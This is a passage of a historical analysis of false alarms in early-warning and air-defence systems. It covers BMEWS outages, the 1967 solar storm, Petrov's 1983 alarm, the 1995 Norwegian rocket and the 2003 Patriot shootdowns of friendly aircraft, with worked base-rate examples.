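Ray's history also helps explain how one fault could cut off stations thousands of miles apart. Thule had two main routes to the south. One was a submarine cable to Newfoundland, followed by microwave links through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other went by radio to Baffin Island and Labrador and then overland. The station at Clear, in Alaska, had one route through western Canada and Montana and another down the Pacific coast to California. All four routes ended in Colorado Springs, where NORAD processed the data and sent it on to SAC.

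The Air Force had rejected plans to send radar data straight to SAC, according to Wainstein and colleagues. SAC's radar display therefore depended on the same lines from Colorado Springs to Omaha as its calls to Air Defense Command. A single break could cut off both, but to the officers in Omaha, losing the radars and losing Colorado Springs looked like two failures that confirmed each other.

### Two lines through one relay

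A shared relay undermines backup lines just as a shared fault undermines a second sensor. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a command post has two lines to a radar station, and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both lines fail on the same day once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years.

Now suppose both lines pass through one relay, which causes half of each line's failures. Each line still fails on one day in 1,000, so a technician who tests the lines separately will notice nothing unusual. But the relay fails on one day in 2,000 and cuts both lines, so the command post loses contact about once every five and a half years.

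To judge whether a silence means an attack, the officers also need to know how likely an attack is on any given day. The table assumes that this chance is one in a million and that an attack would certainly cut every line. It compares the chance of an attack with the rate of accidental silences.

| Arrangement | Days on which every line fails by accident | Chance that a silence means an attack |
|---|---|---|
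| Two independent lines | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Three independent lines | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 999 in 1,000 |
| Two or three lines through the shared relay | About 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 500 |

An officer who wrongly believes that two lines are independent will put the chance of an attack at one in two, when it is really about one in 500. Adding a third line through the same relay barely changes how often the command post loses contact, but it makes the officer almost certain of an attack when all three fail. Backup lines that share a weak point can therefore be more dangerous than a single line that everyone knows is unreliable.

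Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US defence secretary, gave the same warning about sensors in 1987, according to a summary by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2018). He thought a launch on false data was more likely during a limited nuclear attack that commanders had misunderstood.

### May 1967: a solar storm that looked like jamming

By 1967 BMEWS had three radar stations running, in Greenland, in Alaska and at Fylingdales in England. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* recounts that all three were disrupted on 23 May. The radars seemed to be jammed, as if an enemy were transmitting radio noise to hide real echoes. CBS News' *Powerful solar storm triggered 1967 military alert* notes that American planners regarded an attack on the early-warning radars as an act of war.

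The noise came from the sun. A radar sends out a pulse and detects its faint echo, which strong radio noise at the same frequency can mask. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp and colleagues, 2016) reports that a huge solar burst caused interference between 0.01 and 9 gigahertz. The BMEWS radars operated within that range, at just over 0.4 gigahertz.

The duty controller and senior officers at SAC's headquarters spoke by telephone with NORAD and the Pentagon. They had less than 30 minutes to decide whether the interference was natural or masking an attack, according to National Geographic. SAC already had nuclear-armed bombers in the air on routine patrol, and it now readied more on the ground. Some crews seem to have gone as far as the runway, but EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* cautions that there is no detailed account of what each base did.

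NORAD's own solar forecasters had been expecting trouble, because a large group of sunspots had come into view five days earlier and Air Force observers had predicted a major storm. When NORAD's command post asked whether anything significant was happening on the sun, the forecaster Arnold Snyder replied, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," and then gave the details more calmly. The forecasters persuaded their superiors that the storm was the cause, and the extra bombers stayed on the ground.

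How close this came to disaster is unclear. Knipp told CBS News that reports from NORAD and SAC had apparently crossed at the Pentagon on their way to the president. She did not know whether the country had been on the verge of something worse or whether "cooler heads" had been in control throughout. Her uncertainty fits the evidence better than the American Geophysical Union's headline about the brink of war.

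The radars were thousands of miles apart, but the sun could interfere with all of them at once. An earlier solar burst that day had also degraded the radio links between SAC and its aircraft. One natural event had thus produced two signs that officers might expect from an attack, and it would have made bombers harder to contact after takeoff. More radars of the same type would have suffered the same interference. Evidence from solar observatories, which used a different kind of instrument, resolved the doubt.

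The forecasters' explanation did not reach everyone who needed it. Knipp and her colleagues write that agencies outside NORAD made "uninformed decisions" because they did not know about the storm. The Air Force afterwards expanded its solar forecasting and began using it in military decisions. Operators later made a similar mistake when they took a fire at a broken gas pipeline for a laser blinding a warning satellite's infrared sensor, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

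### A bomb alarm with three signals

Engineers can make a lost connection less ambiguous by building a sensor that sends a distinct signal just before an explosion destroys it. Western Union, the telegraph company, built a network of such sensors for the Air Force, called the Bomb Alarm System. It began full operation in September 1962, with sensors around nearly 100 American cities and bases and at the radar stations in Greenland and Alaska, according to an official NORAD history (1967). The sensors reacted to the flash of a nuclear explosion. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* explains that confirming whether a bomb had exploded would help leaders avoid launching missiles by mistake.

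Each location had three sensors, far enough apart that one explosion should not destroy them all before one could report it. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms* describes the tones the sensors sent, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes the colours that officers saw.

| Signal from the sensor | Colour on the display | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
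| Steady tone | Green | Sensor working, no explosion |
| Two different tones in quick sequence | Red | Nuclear explosion |
| No tone | Yellow | Sensor or line out of service |

With this design, a broken line looked different from a destroyed city as long as the circuits worked. In November 1965 a power failure in the north-eastern United States cut off signals from 13 locations. Investigators found that the relay stations had lost power, not the sensors as they had first thought. According to the Foundation, all the affected alarms should have shown yellow, but circuit errors turned two of them red. The display was then consistent with a blackout caused by nuclear explosions. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

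Chiles places the false signals in Arizona and South Carolina, and their distance from the blackout would have made the pattern less convincing. Western Union later began equipping its major relay stations with diesel generators.

### January 1968: the bomber near Thule

On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out near Thule aboard a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs. The crew bailed out before they could contact SAC, and the empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the sea ice. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), the crash was the last of several accidents that led the United States to stop keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times.

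The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation lists three ways NORAD could learn whether Thule was intact: direct radio, the bomb alarm, and a radio relay through the B-52. In the later accounts of 1961, a bomber near Thule provided the independent check that ruled out an attack. If a weapon on the B-52 had produced a nuclear explosion close enough to the base in 1968, both radio links would have been lost and the bomb alarm would have shown red. Officers could hardly have guessed that this was an accident, especially since the president's approved flight routes showed no bomber near Thule.

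A nuclear explosion was a real possibility because designers could not then guarantee that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives would produce no nuclear yield. None occurred, so this sequence remains hypothetical.

In a story posted online in 2002, Wentworth reports that a false alert did happen, based on what a late friend had told him about working in Thule's submarine cable building. In this account, the B-52 hit the bomb-alarm cable, the damage sent a false report of a nuclear detonation to the United States, and SAC went to a higher state of alert.

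There are good reasons to doubt this story. It is second-hand and appeared 34 years after the crash, and a cable worker in Greenland was unlikely to know what SAC's displays showed. The Foundation puts the crash seven miles offshore, but in the recollection the aircraft narrowly missed the cable building. A cut cable should also have produced silence and a yellow light, although the errors of 1965 show that a false red was possible. The Foundation's account, which draws on Sagan, discusses a red signal at Thule only as something a nuclear explosion would have caused.

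The alarm may not even have been running by then. The Air Force museum gives its years of operation as 1961 to 1967, but NORAD's history records 99 locations in service at the start of 1967 and plans to modernise them. A temporary loss of contact with Thule is plausible, since Wentworth's friend recalled an order to shut down outgoing communications. The false detonation report should count as unconfirmed.

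### October 2010: fifty missiles stop answering

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The squadron had five underground launch control centers, each normally responsible for ten missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine explains that the centers send each missile electronic queries to check its condition. This polling works much like the ping in the hypothetical case.

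The centers shared a communication system, so they had to take turns transmitting. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an Air Force spokesman says that one center apparently "didn't wait to take its turn" and transmitted in the wrong time slot. The magazine compares the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews received error messages and "launch facility down" warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage*, although nothing had happened to the missiles.

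The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They switched control of all 50 missiles to one center, then brought all but one of the others back into the network. Early press reports blamed a power failure, and Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) repeated that explanation. The Air Force denied it and suspected a faulty piece of communications hardware. Its experts thought similar failures had occurred at bases in Montana and North Dakota in the late 1990s. The military opened an investigation, which Scully reported would last months.

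The failure raised no attack warning because it affected the links between launch crews and their own missiles, while the satellites and radars that detect a foreign launch report through other channels. In 1961, by contrast, SAC lost contact with the radars that would have detected incoming missiles, and this happened during a crisis. At Warren, the more immediate worry was a break-in, because the loss of contact also disabled the silos' intrusion alarms, according to the press reports. The country was not on high alert, so officials left the backup launch systems inactive and sent security teams to inspect the silos.

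Polling shows whether a query arrived and its reply came back, so a missing reply could mean a fault in the missile, the cable or the center that sent the query. When 50 missiles stop answering together, a fault in the channel they share is much more likely than 50 separate breakdowns. But sabotage of the cable could produce the same warnings, so the crews could not rule it out by sending more queries over the same channel. Security teams with television cameras took several hours to check all 50 sites, far longer than the 15 minutes Power had believed he might have in November 1961.

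## Sunlight and a research rocket taken for missiles: the Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

The two best-known Soviet and Russian false alarms began with data that arrived intact, unlike the American incidents of 1961 and 1967, in which officers had to interpret missing or jammed data. On 26 September 1983, Soviet software classified what was probably sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a scientific rocket off Norway that resembled a submarine-launched missile. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in 1983, correctly judged the alarm to be false. What is known of Soviet launch procedures suggests that a mistake by him would probably not have led to a launch, although many accounts credit him with preventing a nuclear war.

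### Watching the edge of the Earth

American warning satellites look straight down at the Earth, but those in the Soviet system, called Oko ("eye"), viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that each satellite had this view from the highest point of its elongated orbit, over northern Europe.

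This angle reduced background light in two ways. Once a missile had climbed high enough, its hot exhaust stood out against black space instead of bright clouds and snow. Sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds also had to pass through a lot of air to reach the satellite. Forden and his co-authors believe the sensors worked at infrared wavelengths near 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres, which water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air absorb strongly. Missile exhaust contains the same gases, but they are hot enough to glow brightly at those wavelengths.

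The air also hid the missile until it had risen at least 10 km, so the designers gave up detecting it in roughly the first minute of flight in return for fewer false alarms.

In a 2002 history of the system, Podvig calculates that each satellite had a suitable view for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage needed at least four satellites. The designers planned for nine, so that several could watch the same area and the sun would be unlikely to blind them all. By Podvig's count, the system had seven working satellites in 1982, when it formally entered service, and did not reach nine until 1987.

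The satellites were also unreliable. Of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each carried a package that automatically destroyed the satellite if it lost contact with the ground. Eleven of 31 satellites blew up this way before engineers removed the packages in 1983.

### How sunlight could look like five launches

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was nearing the highest point of its orbit. According to Forden and colleagues, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a missile field in Montana, would have led to the sun when the alarm sounded.

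Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, so only a little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that clouds acted as mirrors and sent a much stronger beam towards the sensor. The grazing angle that normally kept sunlight out helped to produce this reflection. High clouds would have made the effect worse, because there is less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds reflected the sun, the computer registered one launch, then a second, and eventually five.

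This explanation is a reconstruction. Forden and his co-authors call the clouds a "guess", based on orbits and physics, and did not establish that there were high clouds over Malmstrom that day. Podvig's broader diagnosis, in his history, is that the software could not cope properly with reflections of the sun, which could be true wherever the clouds were.

### What Petrov saw and what he reported

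Chatham House, a London research institute, has reconstructed Petrov's decision, mostly from interviews he gave years later. He was in command that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow, because a colleague was ill. He had to check any alarm and tell his superiors whether it was real.

The console rated the warning's reliability "3", the highest level. Petrov checked the readings from other satellites, and they matched. This is hard to reconcile with the cloud explanation, since a mirror-like reflection should reach only a satellite in the right position. Perhaps all the readings passed through the same faulty software, or perhaps Petrov misremembered.

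He then looked for visual confirmation. The satellites carried smaller telescopes that gave operators a wide-angle picture, but accounts differ on whether these helped. Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented a visual check, while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that Petrov recognised the alarm as false after checking visually.

Petrov's main reason for doubt was the number of missiles. He had been trained to expect a massive American strike, and Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* quotes his later explanation that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also did not expect an attack to come from a single base.

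His second reason was that the system was new and he knew it was flawed. He was an engineer and had spent several weeks debugging its main computer. The top reliability rating made him more suspicious, because he did not think the system could be that reliable under the conditions.

Petrov's third reason, the lack of confirmation from radar, appears in many accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. It was probably weak evidence when he made his decision. Soviet radars could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact, whereas satellites could give about 30 minutes' warning. Petrov decided in less than five minutes, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. Even if the missiles had been real, the radars would not have detected them until about ten minutes later.

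Petrov said afterwards that he had put the odds at 50/50. Satellite faults were common and the Soviet Union had never suffered a nuclear attack, so the base rate alone favoured a false alarm. But his main argument depended on how many launches the reflection happened to produce. If it had produced hundreds, the alarm would have matched the attack he had learned to expect.

Accounts also disagree about what Petrov told his superiors. Forden writes that he refused to pass the alert on. The Sun Journal reports that he telephoned them and said firmly that it was a false alarm, and Podvig and Chatham House support this. This version is more plausible because his superiors probably already knew about the alert. Peace Magazine reports that the system had sent it to the General Staff automatically, but Forden, Podvig and Postol treat this only as a possibility, inferred from Petrov's recollection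 that the staff were calling him for information.

Petrov believed that the investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the hardware had been rushed into service. He said in 2004 that if he had received a decoration, someone else would have had to take the blame, above all the system's designers.

### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Petrov could have prevented a war only if Soviet leaders were ready to launch on a satellite warning if he confirmed it. Podvig argues that Soviet procedures required much more. The table lists the steps he describes, with what is known about each in 1983.

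| Step | Who was responsible | 26 September 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alarm | Computers at Serpukhov-15 | Five launches registered |
| First assessment | Duty officer | Petrov judged it false |
| Further assessment | Early-warning and air-defence command centres | Details unknown |
| Validation | General Staff | Probably received the alert |
| Preliminary command | Political and military leaders, by conference call | Apparently not issued |
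| Confirmation of attack | General Staff, normally from detected nuclear explosions | No explosions |
| Launch order | Political and military leaders | Not issued |

In peacetime, Soviet launch systems could not physically carry out a launch order. The leaders first had to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for sending a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait until sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could decide not to retaliate, and they might have treated a single explosion as an accident.

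Podvig gives two reasons for this caution. The Soviet Union had no radars far outside its borders, so radar confirmation would have come too late for a considered decision to launch on warning. Its planners also expected enough weapons to survive an attack to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive but could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch under attack, but that plan also required detecting explosions first.

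In *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, Hendrickx also thinks that officers higher up could well have called off the alarm when radar failed to confirm it.

The case against the popular story has weaknesses too. Podvig acknowledges that almost no documents exist on Soviet nuclear incidents, so the evidence comes mainly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that the arrangements for launch authority in 1983 were unclear. He also accepts that the command system technically allowed launch on warning, although he thinks using that option would have been extremely risky.

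The preliminary command is a more specific concern. Podvig says the threshold for issuing it was "not prohibitively high" because it was not a launch order, and Chatham House also thinks the 1983 alarm could have prompted it. The command would have allowed at least one reserve command post to order a launch if it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, an arrangement associated with Perimeter. Safety would then have depended partly on explosion sensors and communication links, both of which had given false signs of attack in the United States during the 1960s.

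Petrov was therefore probably not the only thing preventing a nuclear war. But he stopped a false warning early, when he thought it had an even chance of being true. He also spared Soviet leaders a decision about the preliminary command at an especially tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

### A second satellite at a different angle

In the spring of 1984 the Soviet Union placed a warning satellite, Cosmos-1546, in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic. A satellite in this orbit stays above the same point on the equator, so Cosmos-1546 could watch the American missile fields continuously from a second direction.

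The second satellite's view helps identify reflections because a mirror-like cloud sends most of its light in one direction, so a satellite outside that path detects little or nothing. A missile's exhaust radiates in all directions, so both satellites should detect it. Software or an operator can therefore treat a flash that only one satellite detects as probable glare.

Podvig notes that direct sunlight and cloud reflections could also blind the new satellite, but were unlikely to affect satellites in both positions at once. The check still fell short of dual phenomenology, which requires confirmation from sensors that work on different physical principles, because both satellites detected infrared light. They also used the same first-generation equipment, so a fault in shared software could have produced false readings from both.

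Forden and his co-authors suggest that the 1983 alarm prompted this repair. The alarm may have influenced the timing, but the Soviet Union had already registered positions for geostationary warning satellites in 1981. The satellite was also meant to keep some coverage if those in the stretched orbits failed.

Soviet engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections. American satellites of the period scanned the Earth every ten seconds, and their ground systems compared successive scans to distinguish missiles from natural flashes. A missile would usually have moved to a different part of the image between scans, while most natural flashes would hardly have moved.

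A second view requires enough working satellites. The *Blog archive* of the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces project lists a March 2025 report that Russia seemed to be down to three warning satellites. It also lists a December headline that the satellites were "not in good shape" and one from January 2026 that they "may not be dead yet".

### A research rocket that looked like a Trident

The 1995 alarm started with a real rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII that Norwegian and American scientists launched from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but this one was larger than any of them. It climbed to about 1,500 km and fell into the sea near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

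Forden and colleagues explain why the rocket's radar track resembled that of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away below the radar's horizon. The third also burned out below the horizon but coasted up into view, trailing the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then rose at about the speed and height of a Trident's second stage, and the rocket shed its nosecone at about the point where a Trident would. Forden and colleagues think the radar computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm on this combination.

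The rocket was flying away from Russia, which should have been evidence against an attack. But its course crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. It therefore fitted a known threat, in which a nuclear explosion high on that path would blind Russian radars just before a larger attack.

The 1995 rocket was real, so confirmation from a satellite would not have exposed the mistake. The crews needed to know who had launched it and why.

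### The letter that did not reach the radar crews

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry wrote to neighbouring countries, including Russia, giving the launch site, the expected impact areas and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. The exact time depended on the weather.

The letter never reached the radar crews. In *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate, Roberts (1998) said it had been lost in the mail. A Washington Post article by David Hoffman, which Roberts placed in the record, said it was lost in the Russian bureaucracy. Chatham House cites a claim that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it to the General Staff, but considers the matter contested. A 1988 US-Soviet agreement on notification of missile launches did not cover scientific rockets.

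Without the letter, the radar operators risked either raising a false alarm or missing an attack. Nikolai Devyanin, who designed Russia's nuclear briefcase, told Hoffman that they could be reprimanded for a false alarm. They also remembered Mathias Rust, a young German who had flown a small plane through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. If the rocket was a missile, it could hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty decided that it was safer to pass the alert up than to be blamed for a disaster.

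In Devyanin's account, the alert then activated three briefcases, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each briefcase, called a Cheget, connects its holder to the command network and can send permission to fire, but not the launch order. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket with his commanders.

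Forden and his co-authors think that Russia's satellites helped its leaders judge whether the rocket was part of an attack. A shot to blind the radars would make sense only as the start of a larger attack, and the satellites continuously watched the American missile fields and would have detected launches there. But the satellites were not designed to detect missiles launched from submarines, so Russian leaders could not rule out a Trident attack in the same way. This may be why the leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

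### How close did the 1995 alarm come?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian military research institute, saw no danger in it, "none at all". Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents such conflicting accounts together and includes an interview in which Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten.

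Podvig thinks the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but is very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day. In 2005, he had written in PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. He bases his later view on his knowledge of the system and conversations with people who had worked with it, because Russia has never officially disclosed the details.

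Several people had reasons to exaggerate the alarm. A Russian newspaper suggested that week that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons while his army was struggling in Chechnya. Another reported in 1997 that missile-defence officers had used the incident to prove their value and delay a plan to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces. Russian officials who dismissed it also had an interest in making their system look reliable.

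Accounts of the military response also conflict. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says in a short history that Russian submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reportedly did not even reach the launch crews at missile bases. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that the Russians had gone on some sort of alert, though not a full one. He described it as "a greater degree of strategic inquisitiveness".

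It is unclear whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase during the flight. Even if he did, a launch was very unlikely, since there was only one rocket, it was flying away from Russia, and relations with the United States were fairly good. Podvig adds that the Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile and that standard procedure was to wait for explosions.

That procedure may since have changed. In the nuclear doctrine it published in 2020, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking its territory or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig reads these passages as clearly allowing launch on warning. But he suspects Russia may have published them mainly to make an attacker less certain of its response, and that it probably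 still waits for explosions before launching.

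## Air-defence missiles fired at friendly and civilian aircraft

Air-defence missiles are conventional weapons that crews fire at aircraft or missiles that seem to be attacking. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. In all three shootdowns, the crews were responding to a false report of an incoming missile.

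The crew of an air-defence battery or a ship can fire under standing rules, whereas only the president can order an American nuclear launch. An operator can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, which is not possible with a ballistic missile. Real attacks are common in a war zone, so an air-defence alarm is far more likely to be true than a warning of nuclear attack. An air-defence crew may be killed if it waits, while a state with submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate.

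The way people reach the decision is more similar. Software sorts objects by how they move, a missing reply counts as a sign of hostility, and people have little time to check what the screen shows.

### How Patriot software classifies a track

A Patriot battery uses a radar, computers and ground launchers to shoot down aircraft and short-range ballistic missiles. The radar follows each object as a "track", and software compares the track's speed and flight path with those of known threats. The result appears as an icon on the operators' screen, according to MIT Technology Review. Operators therefore see the software's conclusion first and have to look further to find out how well the data support it.

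The battery can also use IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the aircraft's equipment may have failed or the battery may lack the right codes. In combat, however, aircraft have long had to prove that they are friendly. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) warned that crews would almost certainly judge an aircraft hostile, and engage it, if it failed to do so.

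Patriot has two operating modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned of the link from one of the contractor's engineers. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computers ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for intercepting a first salvo of warheads at the edge of space, when a missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic and a greater chance of misidentifying an aircraft.

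When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. It changed that guidance in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile was too fast and complicated for people to control each step. Hawley heard reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war, but no shootdowns. The Army came to rely on automatic mode while cutting operators' training and assigning less experienced crews. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the danger, based on existing research into how people supervise automated systems, but he could not persuade the Army's developers to be more cautious.

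### The Tornado, March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit the second as it began its descent, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when an icon showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. These missiles home in on radar transmissions, so the battery was a plausible target. The IFF equipment queried the track and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

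The software had classified the Tornado as a missile because its criteria were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base fit them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. However, tighter criteria might have missed an unexpected type of missile.

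The lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for classifying a track as hostile, so it did not independently confirm the icon, although it could easily have seemed to.

The Tornado's transponder, the device that answers IFF queries, had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked it before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches during the flight. A British missile unit that regularly tested departing aircraft had not logged a fault either. But investigators found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any query during the mission. The crew could not follow the procedure for returning without IFF because they didn't know theirs had failed.

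The battery could send encrypted "Mode 4" IFF queries, but it also lacked the codes for "Mode 1", a simpler unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because nobody had loaded them. The inquiry counted this as a contributing factor. The codes might not have saved the Tornado, because a power failure could have stopped its replies in both modes.

The battery was also operating "autonomously", which here meant without a direct connection to its headquarters, not under computer control. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to the battalion. The inquiry thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The weak connection may also explain why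 the battery had not received the Mode 1 codes.

If the crew had waited briefly, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms.

It is unclear whether the battery fired in automatic mode. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests that an operator ordered the launch. But Hawley's account of what changed afterwards implies that Patriot units were already using automatic mode. For a crew trained to trust the icon, approving a launch may have differed little from failing to stop one.

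### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and one probably so. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days, over 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged.

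With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate makes a substantial share of the alarms false. The table shows the effect of three invented error rates, assuming the software detects all nine missiles.

| Friendly flights wrongly classified as missiles | False missiles in 41,000 flights | Share of all missile alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | About 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 31% |
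| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

If a system classified 99.99 percent of friendly flights correctly, almost a third of its missile alarms would still be false. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, two of which hit friendly aircraft. The board noted that with about 60 batteries deployed, Patriot radars may have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, each with a small chance of error.

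The board found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that the problem had never been thoroughly fixed. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) had also warned of "too many points of failure" in identifying aircraft. The briefing recommended operating Patriot manually, keeping each battery connected to others and setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft.

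The board also describes an American aircraft that fired on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site.

### The F/A-18, April 2003

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. In effect, operators again had to approve a launch, rather than only being able to veto it.

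On 2 April a Patriot radar reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. At battalion headquarters the tactical director, the officer overseeing the engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only for them to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Once the launchers were ready, the first available one fired.

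The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. His order removed the one safeguard against an automatic launch. The firing logic then worked as designed, launching automatically because a launcher was ready and the system had a ballistic missile track.

The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that uses its own radar to find its target near the end of flight and destroys it by collision. There was no ballistic missile for the radar to find, but an F/A-18 was nearby. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft.

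An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptor after launch, arguing that he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what their training and commanders encouraged. His account of the causes is persuasive, but the director still had a chance to stop the interceptor, and the board had reason to ask why he didn't.

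### More control for operators, and what it cost

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another friendly shootdown less likely, but a ballistic missile could arrive before a crew received permission to fire. Hawley writes that the decision effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so it is unknown how many would have got through under this rule.

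The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over a battery's main actions, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and began teaching operators how to question the system's classifications. But by 2017, according to Hawley, training was not much longer and crews still did not stay in their jobs long enough to become experts. Similar errors still occurred in tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not follow the script.

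Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew in charge is, in practice, fully automatic. People are poor at watching for a rare fault during long uneventful periods. After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley accepts automatic firing in some cases, because an attack by many ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot.

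### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

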